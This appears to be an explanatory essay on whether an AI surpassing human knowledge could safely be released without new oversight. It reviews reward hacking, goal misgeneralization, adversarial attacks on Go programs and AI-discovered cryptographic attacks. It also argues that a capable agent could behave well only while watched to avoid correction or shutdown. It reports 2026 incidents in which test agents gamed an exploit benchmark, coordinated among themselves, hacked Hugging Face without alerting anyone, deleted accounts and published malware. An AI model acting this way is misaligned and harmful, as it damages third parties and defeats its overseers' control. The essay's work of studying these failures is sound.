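# Would an AI That Surpasses Human Knowledge Be Safe to Release Without New Oversight?

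## What does it mean for an AI to surpass human knowledge, and what counts as releasing it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people need thought or training. Most AI systems widely used in 2026 are large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of text. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. For most of the field's history, the people who built AI systems knew more than the systems did about nearly everything that mattered. This is no longer true in some fields. AI systems have found mathematical proofs that no person had found, and some developers want to build systems that learn mostly from their own trials instead of from human records. One such developer is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose founder, the former Google DeepMind researcher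 David Silver, wants "an endlessly learning superintelligence", as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026).

Before releasing an AI that surpasses human knowledge, a developer has to judge a system that outperforms its examiners in the field they are testing. People disagree about whether the checks that exist in December 2026 are good enough for that, partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Surpassing human knowledge" covers several different achievements, "release" can mean anything from a trial with one partner to publishing a file that anyone can copy, and "safe" means little unless the intended use is specified.

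### Three senses of "beyond human knowledge"

Saying that a machine knows something need not imply that it is conscious. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines knowledge as information that helps to solve a task. It represents what people know and what a machine knows as two overlapping sets, H and M, and focuses on M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has. A program can also beat people through raw computing power, without any new ideas. Early chess engines did this by applying human chess knowledge to far more variations than any player could examine.

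AI first reached superhuman skill in single fields. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Kahn recalls that expert commentators were sure its odd-looking 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to the win. A successor, AlphaZero, started from random play with only the rules of the game and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

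Some of what AlphaZero learned about chess could be taught to people. Schut and colleagues searched its internal representations for patterns that were absent from human games, turned them into chess puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at finding the moves it would choose in similar positions. The study covered only four people and one board game, but it suggests that an AI's knowledge can be new to people without being beyond their ability to learn.

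New results in science or mathematics are a different achievement from strong play in a game. A strong move is worth little outside its game, whereas a proof adds to human knowledge as soon as mathematicians accept it. AI has reached this stage. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859 when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof in November 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

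The third sense is general superiority, usually called superintelligence. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in jefftk, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 2026). *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of fields. As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning excellent at some hard tasks but poor at some easier ones, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a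 long job. Models have improved since then, but even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the earliest, still puts the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs ever better AI, in 2027.

The question of release arises even before superintelligence. An AI is a *beyond-human system* if its knowledge or skill in some important field exceeds that of the best human experts, and such systems already exist in parts of mathematics. AlphaZero does not qualify because chess is not important in this sense. A program that can only play board games has no means of hurting anyone. A system that surpassed every expert in virology or computer security would qualify, even if it failed at simple tasks such as counting the apples in a photograph.

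### How a system gets past its teachers

Developers have two basic ways of teaching a model. Physics World reported that Silver has compared the first to a student cramming for an exam and the second to a baby exploring its world.

A language model is first trained by imitation. It takes in vast amounts of text and learns which words tend to follow which. Human evaluators then mark its answers up or down, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Both stages depend on what people already know. Evaluators who judged as the Go commentators did would have marked move 37 down, and training would have made moves like it rarer. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this kind of marking "human prejudgement" because evaluators score an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that a system trained this way cannot discover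 better strategies that its evaluators fail to appreciate.

A model trained to imitate people can still outperform any one of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only to imitate records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the records. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three ways this can happen. People make different mistakes, so a model that gives the most common answer avoids many of them. People also write more about what they know well, so the model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers. And it can combine facts that no one person knew all of. In one of their experiments, simulated experts each had only a fifth of the facts right, yet a model that learned from 100 of them answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly. The knowledge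 the model combines must still come from someone in the group.

Learning from experience, or reinforcement learning, removes that condition. The system acts, and training adjusts it based on the results to increase a numerical signal called a *reward*. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it worked.

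The program began with a neural network set to random values and played against itself. In each position the network made a first guess at the best move, and the program then looked ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually turned up a better move than the guess. At the end of the game the rules decided who had won. Training then changed the network to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

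In it, z is the actual result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted, so the first term shrinks as its predictions improve. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities, p, come closer to those the search produced, π. The last term keeps the network's internal values, θ, from growing too large. A better network made the next search stronger, the stronger search gave the network better moves to learn from, and this cycle continued for 4.9 million games over about three days. The method has no ceiling at human level because the score comes from the actual results of games, and no term in the formula refers to human games or opinions.

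After 72 hours of training, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Part of that margin came from a better network design. A fairer comparison is with a second network of the same design, which the researchers trained to predict human experts' moves. The second network predicted those moves more accurately than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. The self-taught player also learned skills in an unfamiliar order, and only late in its training learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once. For a while, it would have been wrong to assume that it knew the basics because it played well.

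Go has exact rules and a clear winner, unlike most real-world problems. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing systems never moved beyond closed problems like Go to open-ended ones. They propose basing an AI's rewards on measurements of the world, such as a material's tensile strength or a user's resting heart rate, and using the user's feedback to guide which measurements count. Mathematics and programming fall between games and open-ended problems because a computer can check a proof or run a test. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

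Today's language models use both methods, and researchers dispute how much the second adds. Usually the model makes a batch of attempts at a problem, an automatic check marks the correct ones, and training makes those more likely. If no attempt is correct, the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a result that worries sceptics. After such training, a model often does better on its first try, but given many tries it solves no more problems than before, and sometimes fewer. This suggests that training sharpened an ability the model already had. The paper itself argues that a well-chosen sequence of problems can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this view with evidence that a model can master small steps it is able to solve and chain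 them into lines of reasoning it never produced before training.

So learning from experience can stall when there is no usable reward or when the model never gets a first lucky success. Neither obstacle is specific to human level, and the mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to argue that human level is a barrier where a computer can check the answers. The drawback is that training on outcomes instead of human ratings can reward an answer that no rater understood.

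### What a developer can take back

*Release* means making a system available outside its developer. Access usually widens in steps, and at each step the developer can undo less.

*Internal use* is when a developer puts a system to work before releasing it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. The developer can still stop, retrain or delete the system without asking anyone, but it cannot reverse what the system has already done through an internet connection. Outsiders may not know that the system exists, so the same document calls for ways to inform outside authorities of internal uses that cross regulatory thresholds.

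When only *chosen partners* have access, a developer can still end it at short notice, and the partners are few enough to ask each one what it did with the system. *Paid access* opens the system to anyone with an account, but the model stays on computers that the developer or its host controls. The developer can therefore block a customer, watch for abuse, correct a fault for everybody at once or restore an older version. Its monitoring is limited, though, because it sees people's requests but seldom what they do with the answers. Withdrawing the model also becomes more disruptive once hospitals or software firms have built their work around it.

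The last step is *open weights*, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download and run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Users can remove the safeguards with further training, and can even damage them by accident while adapting the model to a harmless task. Corrections reach only those who choose to install them. But open weights also let outside researchers inspect the model, let hospitals run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and prevent a few companies from controlling who benefits. The largest models also need a lot of computing power to run, which limits who can abuse them. Tse and colleagues do not conclude that developers should keep frontier weights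 closed, but they do conclude that the results of tests before an open release should trigger caution sooner, because so few safeguards remain afterwards.

The developer of a beyond-human system also cannot recall the knowledge the system has shared, at any step of release. If a model finds a new way to break a cipher and somebody outside reads it, the developer cannot take the method back by switching off the model.

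### What "safe" means, and what counts as oversight

Engineers call a system safe when its risk is acceptably low, even if some risk remains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows an international standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and it describes risk management as reducing both to an acceptable level. On this approach, an AI that surpasses human knowledge is safe if the chance of catastrophic harm, meaning deaths on a large scale or damage that a society could not repair, is acceptably low for a stated use. The stated use matters because the same model may be harmless when it can only send proofs to a proof checker and dangerous when it can send email and spend money. The paper adds that developers must also consider foreseeable misuse, and that methods for anticipating misuse of the most advanced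 systems remain immature. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement that no test can settle.

Harm can come from people who use the system or from the system itself. Bengio and colleagues call these malicious use and malfunction, and separate them from systemic risks such as job losses, which can follow even when every system works as intended. Asking a model for help with a biological weapon is malicious use. It is a malfunction when a model, without being told to, breaks into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Misuse requires access, so the danger grows as a release widens, but a malfunction can happen even during internal use. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that openness makes it worse. That is a fair view of how loss of control might start, but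 it would be harder to end if thousands of strangers held copies of the model.

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Usage varies widely, and the loosest includes a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses three bands of severity from the research organisation Apollo Research: "deviation", which does harm below the level of a national emergency; "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and difficult but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. A society might accept some risk of deviation in exchange for a cure or a cheaper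 source of energy, but it could not recover from a strict loss of control and apply what it had learned.

*Oversight* is the testing, monitoring and authority to stop by which people keep a system within limits. Several kinds already exist:

- Developers test their own models and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable ones. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.
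- Independent evaluators, who neither belong to the developer nor depend on it for their verdict, test some models.
- Companies that host a model can monitor its use and cut off customers.
- Governments run testing institutes, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of this practice into law.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most of this was voluntary. *New* oversight means binding requirements or powers beyond those in force in December 2026, such as a duty to pass an outside test before release where none now applies.

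Whether an AI that surpasses human knowledge would be safe to release without new oversight depends on three questions that people often argue about together. What could go wrong when a system acts on knowledge that the people around it lack? What evidence would show that the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low? Who judges that evidence, and what power do they have to refuse a release? A good answer to one question doesn't answer the others. A developer may run excellent tests but have a commercial reason to interpret the results favorably, while a regulator with full power to block a release may have no reliable test.

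## Why is behaviour in unfamiliar territory hard to predict?

Developers learn how an AI behaves by watching it in situations they can arrange. These observations are a good guide to its later behaviour only if the later situations are similar. For an AI that surpasses human knowledge, they often won't be, because people want it to do things nobody has done before, such as develop a new branch of chemistry, and developers can't assemble test cases from a field that doesn't exist yet.

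A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. A shift can expose a fault in the reward, in the goal the system learned from the reward, or in the system's skill. Researchers have produced all three kinds of fault in small, harmless systems, where they could see exactly what went wrong.

### Rewards that only approximate what people want

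A reward is a number, and most of what people want can't be expressed as one, so developers reward something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described training an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, yet the agent scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average.

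The training had worked as designed. Points are a fair measure of how well players are doing when they are trying to win a race, and the researchers had considered only such players. The agent found a strategy unlike those players' strategies, in which its points were unrelated to how well it raced.

A more capable system can make more mistakes of this kind than a weaker one, because it searches more widely for ways to raise its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents of varying ability deliberately flawed rewards and compared the results with what the designers wanted. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and did worse on the real objective. In one traffic simulation, the aim was short journeys, but the reward was for high average speed. A larger network learned to hold back the cars it controlled so that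 the other cars could go faster, and the average journey took longer. In some of the experiments, the bad behaviour appeared abruptly once agents passed a certain level of ability, so tests on slightly weaker agents would not have revealed it.

Human feedback can replace a hand-written score when people recognise what they want but cannot write it down. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes a system that learns to predict which behaviour people prefer and uses the prediction as its reward. A non-expert could teach a simulated robot to backflip with as little as 30 minutes of feedback. DeepMind's safety reason for this work was that a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. But anyone can see whether a robot has turned over and landed on its feet, and a predictor of human preferences is only an approximation.

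Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system pushes hard against such an approximation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people for enough ratings would have cost too much, so they let one large model play the part of the human judges. Smaller models learned to predict its verdicts. The researchers then generated many answers to each question, picked the one that a small model liked best, and checked what the large model thought of it. The true quality of the chosen answers followed this curve:

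R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in quality according to the large model, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's original ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the small model's errors reduce the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/2β. By d = α/β the gain has fallen to zero, although the small model's scores have kept rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

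Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the large model's scores for comparison. In a field where a system outperforms every expert, developers have no similarly reliable check, so they see only the rising score. A proof checker can fill that role in mathematics, but no program can determine whether a new economic policy or an unfamiliar drug is what people wanted.

### Goals that fit the training and fail outside it

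Even a perfect reward would not determine which goal a system learns to pursue. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to reward. If two goals would have earned the same reward in every training situation, the reward does not make the system any more likely to learn the one the developers intended.

A clear demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game where a character runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles and enemies. The agent earned a reward only when it reached a coin, which was what the researchers wanted it to do, so the reward contained no error. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right-hand end, so both "get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" fitted everything the agent had experienced.

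The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It was competently pursuing something its designers had never asked for. If it had lost its skill, it would have fallen into a pit and the failure would have been obvious. In a more powerful system, competent pursuit of the wrong goal is more worrying than a loss of skill, because the system applies the abilities that make it useful to that goal.

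Putting the coin in random places during training made the failure rarer, and it became rarer still as the share of such levels grew. This remedy is effective if developers already know that the coin's position matters. The CoinRun agent was tiny by current standards, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often today's models learn the wrong goal. It does show that more than one goal can produce good behaviour throughout training. The developers of a beyond-human system would have to think of the other possible goals before they could vary the training to rule them out.

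Further training can correct a wrong goal after the system has acted on it, as long as the first mistake is not too harmful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies reinforcement learning in brains and machines, explains the difficulty by distinguishing the reward from the system's own estimate of it. Many systems learn such an estimate and use it to compare plans, much as AlphaGo Zero predicted the result of a game from the position on the board. The estimate is good for familiar plans but may be badly wrong for new ones. After the system carries out a new plan, the real reward corrects the estimate. If the plan was to copy itself to an outside computer or to change its own reward, the correction comes too late.

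Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses to try an addictive drug. The person knows the drug would feel good and make them want more, but judges the plan by their current values and says no. Most people would call this wise, but the same foresight is a problem for anyone trying to control what an agent wants by choosing its rewards, because the agent can predict how a reward would change its wants and act to avoid it.

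### Superhuman skill with gaps in it

A system may have the right goal and still fail in ways that its record gives no reason to expect. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and it plays better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This program learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo. Its final version won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

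The attacker plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It wins against KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that strong players seldom reach. KataGo's stones form a closed ring around a group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, though a competent human player would see the danger. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, and a human expert learned to use it without a computer's help.

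Millions of games of self-play had not removed this weakness. A program that plays itself trains on the positions that two players of its own kind tend to reach, and neither player had any reason to build such rings. A win rate against ordinary opponents measures average performance, so it can be nearly perfect even if the program has never learned to handle a whole class of positions.

After researchers found the weakness, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against it. The first, by KataGo's developers, added hand-made examples of the ring positions to the program's training, but a new attacker beat that version in 91 percent of games. The second alternated between training the program to beat an attacker and training a new attacker to beat the program. After the last round, a freshly trained attacker still won 81 percent of games.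 The third replaced the type of neural network that Go programs normally use with a different one, and an attacker won 78 percent of games against it. The defences stopped some known attacks, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

A Go program ought to be easy to defend, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the program can practise against as many opponents as its developers can afford. The result is therefore discouraging for systems that work in the open world. However, the attackers had a frozen copy of KataGo to practise on, which a developer can sometimes withhold. A company that hosts its own model can limit the number of attempts, but publishing the weights gives every attacker a frozen copy.

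### The plan to learn without human data

Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of AI to rely on human text much less than today's models. They describe agents that learn continuously for months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation, and that pursue goals far in the future. A single step might bring no benefit, or even do harm, and still contribute to eventual success. They also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. They argue that a model trained on human thought from a thousand years ago would have inherited the mistakes of that time, and that only contact with the world could correct them.

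The two authors propose keeping such an agent steerable by letting the user's feedback guide which measurements count towards its reward. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output a single number as the reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would learn to raise the resulting number, and the user's reports of satisfaction would gradually change how the network combined the measurements. They suggest that a small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of independent learning.

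Silver and Sutton name several dangers in their own proposal. An agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer opportunities to step in, so it requires more trust. Systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. Against this they set three safety benefits:

- An agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes, for example in a pandemic or after a hardware fault, and it could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it.
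- Developers can often correct a wrong reward step by step. An agent told to make paperclips could receive a different reward when people became worried, long before it had used up the Earth's resources.
- Experiments in the physical world take time. Drug trials cannot finish overnight however clever the designer is, and this may slow down an AI that is trying to improve itself.

They add that adjusting the reward, like setting goals for people, does not guarantee that a system will pursue exactly what people intend (perfect alignment).

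Byrnes agrees with much of this forecast but thinks the safety proposal fails, mainly because of the choice of measurements. Suppose the network can combine a hundred of them. If an extremely capable agent would do something terrible whichever combination it was maximising, a clever method for choosing among the combinations would not help. For example, the surest way to improve a user's fitness figures might be to force the user to exercise. A penalty for signs of distress would give the agent a reason to keep those signs from reaching the sensors.

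Byrnes also doubts that correction by trial and error will keep working. Developers now watch an agent, change the reward when it does something silly, and try again. This has worked well, and he expects it to keep producing impressive systems for some time. But an agent that is good at planning anticipates obstacles, including the possibility that its developers might switch it off or change its goals. It would then have a reason to behave well while they were watching. Silver and Sutton count the ability to work around faulty hardware as a benefit, but an agent could also use that ability to work around a restriction, as agents did in the break-ins of 2026.

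An agent trained only on experience also wouldn't pick up human decency from human text. A language model that has learned to continue what people write tends to continue it as people would, including with kindness. An agent without that training could learn everything about what people feel and still have no motive to care. Byrnes believes that some reward would produce an agent that does care, since something in the human brain has that effect on most people, but he says nobody knows yet what it is.

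The best reply is that an agent that games its reward is a bad product. A system that faked its experimental results would never discover a new material, so developers will have to solve much of this problem before they can build anything powerful enough to be dangerous. Continual learning also helps, because a situation is no longer unfamiliar once the agent has been through it. Byrnes agrees that this helps in ordinary situations, but not with actions that cannot be undone.

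Both sides therefore agree that people can correct faults that are visible and reversible, but they disagree about whether the first really dangerous plan would be visible or reversible. Byrnes has the better argument on this point, because Silver and Sutton explain how people would correct the reward but not why a very capable agent would let them. His claim that such an agent would be indifferent to people by default has weaker support, because it rests on reasoning about how these algorithms work, and nobody has yet built a general system of this kind to test it on.

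Another DeepMind team, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), tried to keep agents from carrying out long plans that people do not understand. Their method, MONA, rewards an agent only for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks useful for the future. The agent then gains nothing from setting up a trick that would succeed ten steps later, or from a brilliant step whose value the overseer misses, as the Go commentators missed the value of move 37.

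Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now trying to carry out a purer version of the paper's plan. It will use "no pre-training, no human data", according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (2026), an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). The British government's fund Sovereign AI is among its backers.

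Silver's published remarks on safety are brief. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he said that the company would develop its agents inside simulations, where researchers could watch how they treated others, including less intelligent ones. Ravi Mhatre, one of his investors, told WIRED that the approach might produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Index Ventures, another investor, wrote in *The Superlearner* (2026) that it "pushed hard on governance" and was satisfied with Silver's answers, but did not report what they were. The interview and the investors' announcements include no conditions for a release and identify nobody outside the company who could prevent one.

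Simulations are a sensible place to start, because researchers can repeat a situation thousands of times and a badly behaved agent hurts nobody. But as evidence about the real world, they have the weakness that CoinRun exposed. An agent that treats weaker agents well throughout training may have learned to value them, or may have learned that cooperation earns more reward in that simulation. Researchers could tell these apart by varying the simulation, if they thought of the right variations. Training in simulation also gives up one of the three benefits that Silver and Sutton claimed, the delay imposed by having to run experiments in the physical world. Mhatre's hope also conflicts with Byrnes's argument, because leaving out human text removes some examples of cruelty and deceit but removes the good examples as well.

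Researchers disagree about how much danger follows from this. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. They hold that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that if researchers build one with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that research on faulty rewards and distribution shift can establish that particular failures occur, but does not yield a probability of extinction. They add that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must also explain how the first failure would spread, why nobody would stop it and why people could not recover.

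Their caution fits the evidence. The boat, the coin and the Go program show that such failures happen and can be hard to fix, but none of the three hurt anyone. The lack of evidence about catastrophic failures is also a problem for a developer who wants to release a beyond-human system. The developer can't show that the chance of such a failure is acceptably low if nobody can estimate it.

### Discoveries that arrive before defences

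A system can also be dangerous when it does exactly what its user asked. If it searches where no expert has looked, nobody knows beforehand what it will find, and some discoveries help attackers before they help anyone else. Two cryptography results from 2026 show how this can happen and how it can turn out well.

HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break many older methods if engineers manage to build one large enough. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.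 This reduces an attacker's work by far more than half, because a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. The search took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026).

No one was using HAWK yet, so an attacker had nothing to break into. The results Anthropic published on November 30 came closer to systems that matter, because an internal Claude model had studied lattice cryptography, the mathematical family that includes the main new US standards. One of the four resulting papers describes a new attack on certain problems in that family, but the attack would need a quantum computer. The other three support the security of some lattice systems.

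The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

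These cases are a reason to use such models as well as a reason not to release them carelessly. It is much better to find a flaw in a candidate standard than in one that banks and hospitals already depend on, and three papers that support the security of existing methods are useful to defenders. If a developer kept its models away from cryptography, the flaws would still be there for somebody else to find.

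The outcome was good partly because Anthropic ran the searches itself and chose to publish the results, and because nobody depended on HAWK, so its designers could withdraw it in a day. Replacing a method that is built into phones, payment systems and government networks takes years. If the method protects secrets, replacing it doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can read later. After a release, anyone with $100,000 and access to an equally capable model could run a similar search and keep the result secret, unless the developer noticed and blocked the search.

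Testing before release can show that a model is good at finding attacks, but not which attacks it will find. Specialists had reviewed HAWK for two years without seeing any hint of the attack on it.

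## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

The boat, the coin and the Go program all failed inside games. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta went beyond their test environments and entered other organisations' computers. None of them was a superintelligence, but they acted on the real world, and many left long records of their reasoning. These cases are therefore the best evidence so far of what a skilled system does when its task leads to a situation its developer had not planned for.

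### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The OpenAI agents that broke into it in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent has to retrieve a secret string of characters, the "flag", from a target program, and its instructions allow it to use only one particular flaw. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents on July 7. It intended each to work alone and without internet access, and it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

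Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

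The trouble started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the permitted flaw. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass and found they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was not using such a check, but the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the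 hope of learning how the check worked.

Between July 11 and July 13, about 700 agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code. Their written reasoning shows that many of them recognised the attack as outside their task. One argued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and did not join. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

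OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. On July 19, agents took control of some of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the company received an alert about its own systems. It linked the alert to the break-in the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the weakness it had found and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some of these early signs could have prompted a faster response.

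METR's investigation is the most detailed outside account of any of these cases, but OpenAI set its limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company restricted the inquiry to certain dates. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. The investigators could not run the research model. They also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model's analysis often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically.

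Some LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation can edit it. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about the text. It stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI invited the team back twice with more data. The main facts are secure because OpenAI confirmed them despite having good reason to play them down, but the findings about motive are less certain.

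### Anthropic's four incidents, and the others

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September. All four occurred in exercises from the same outside supplier, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its products.

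| Model | When | Status | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Unfinished version of a product | Entered another organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Between April and July 2026 | Product, in a type of test that Anthropic runs before release | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
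| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July 2026 | Product, in the same type of test | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Between April and July 2026 | Internal | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations after its target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

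Anthropic's explanation changed within six weeks. Its July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) On this view, the models attacked real systems because they reasonably believed those systems were part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

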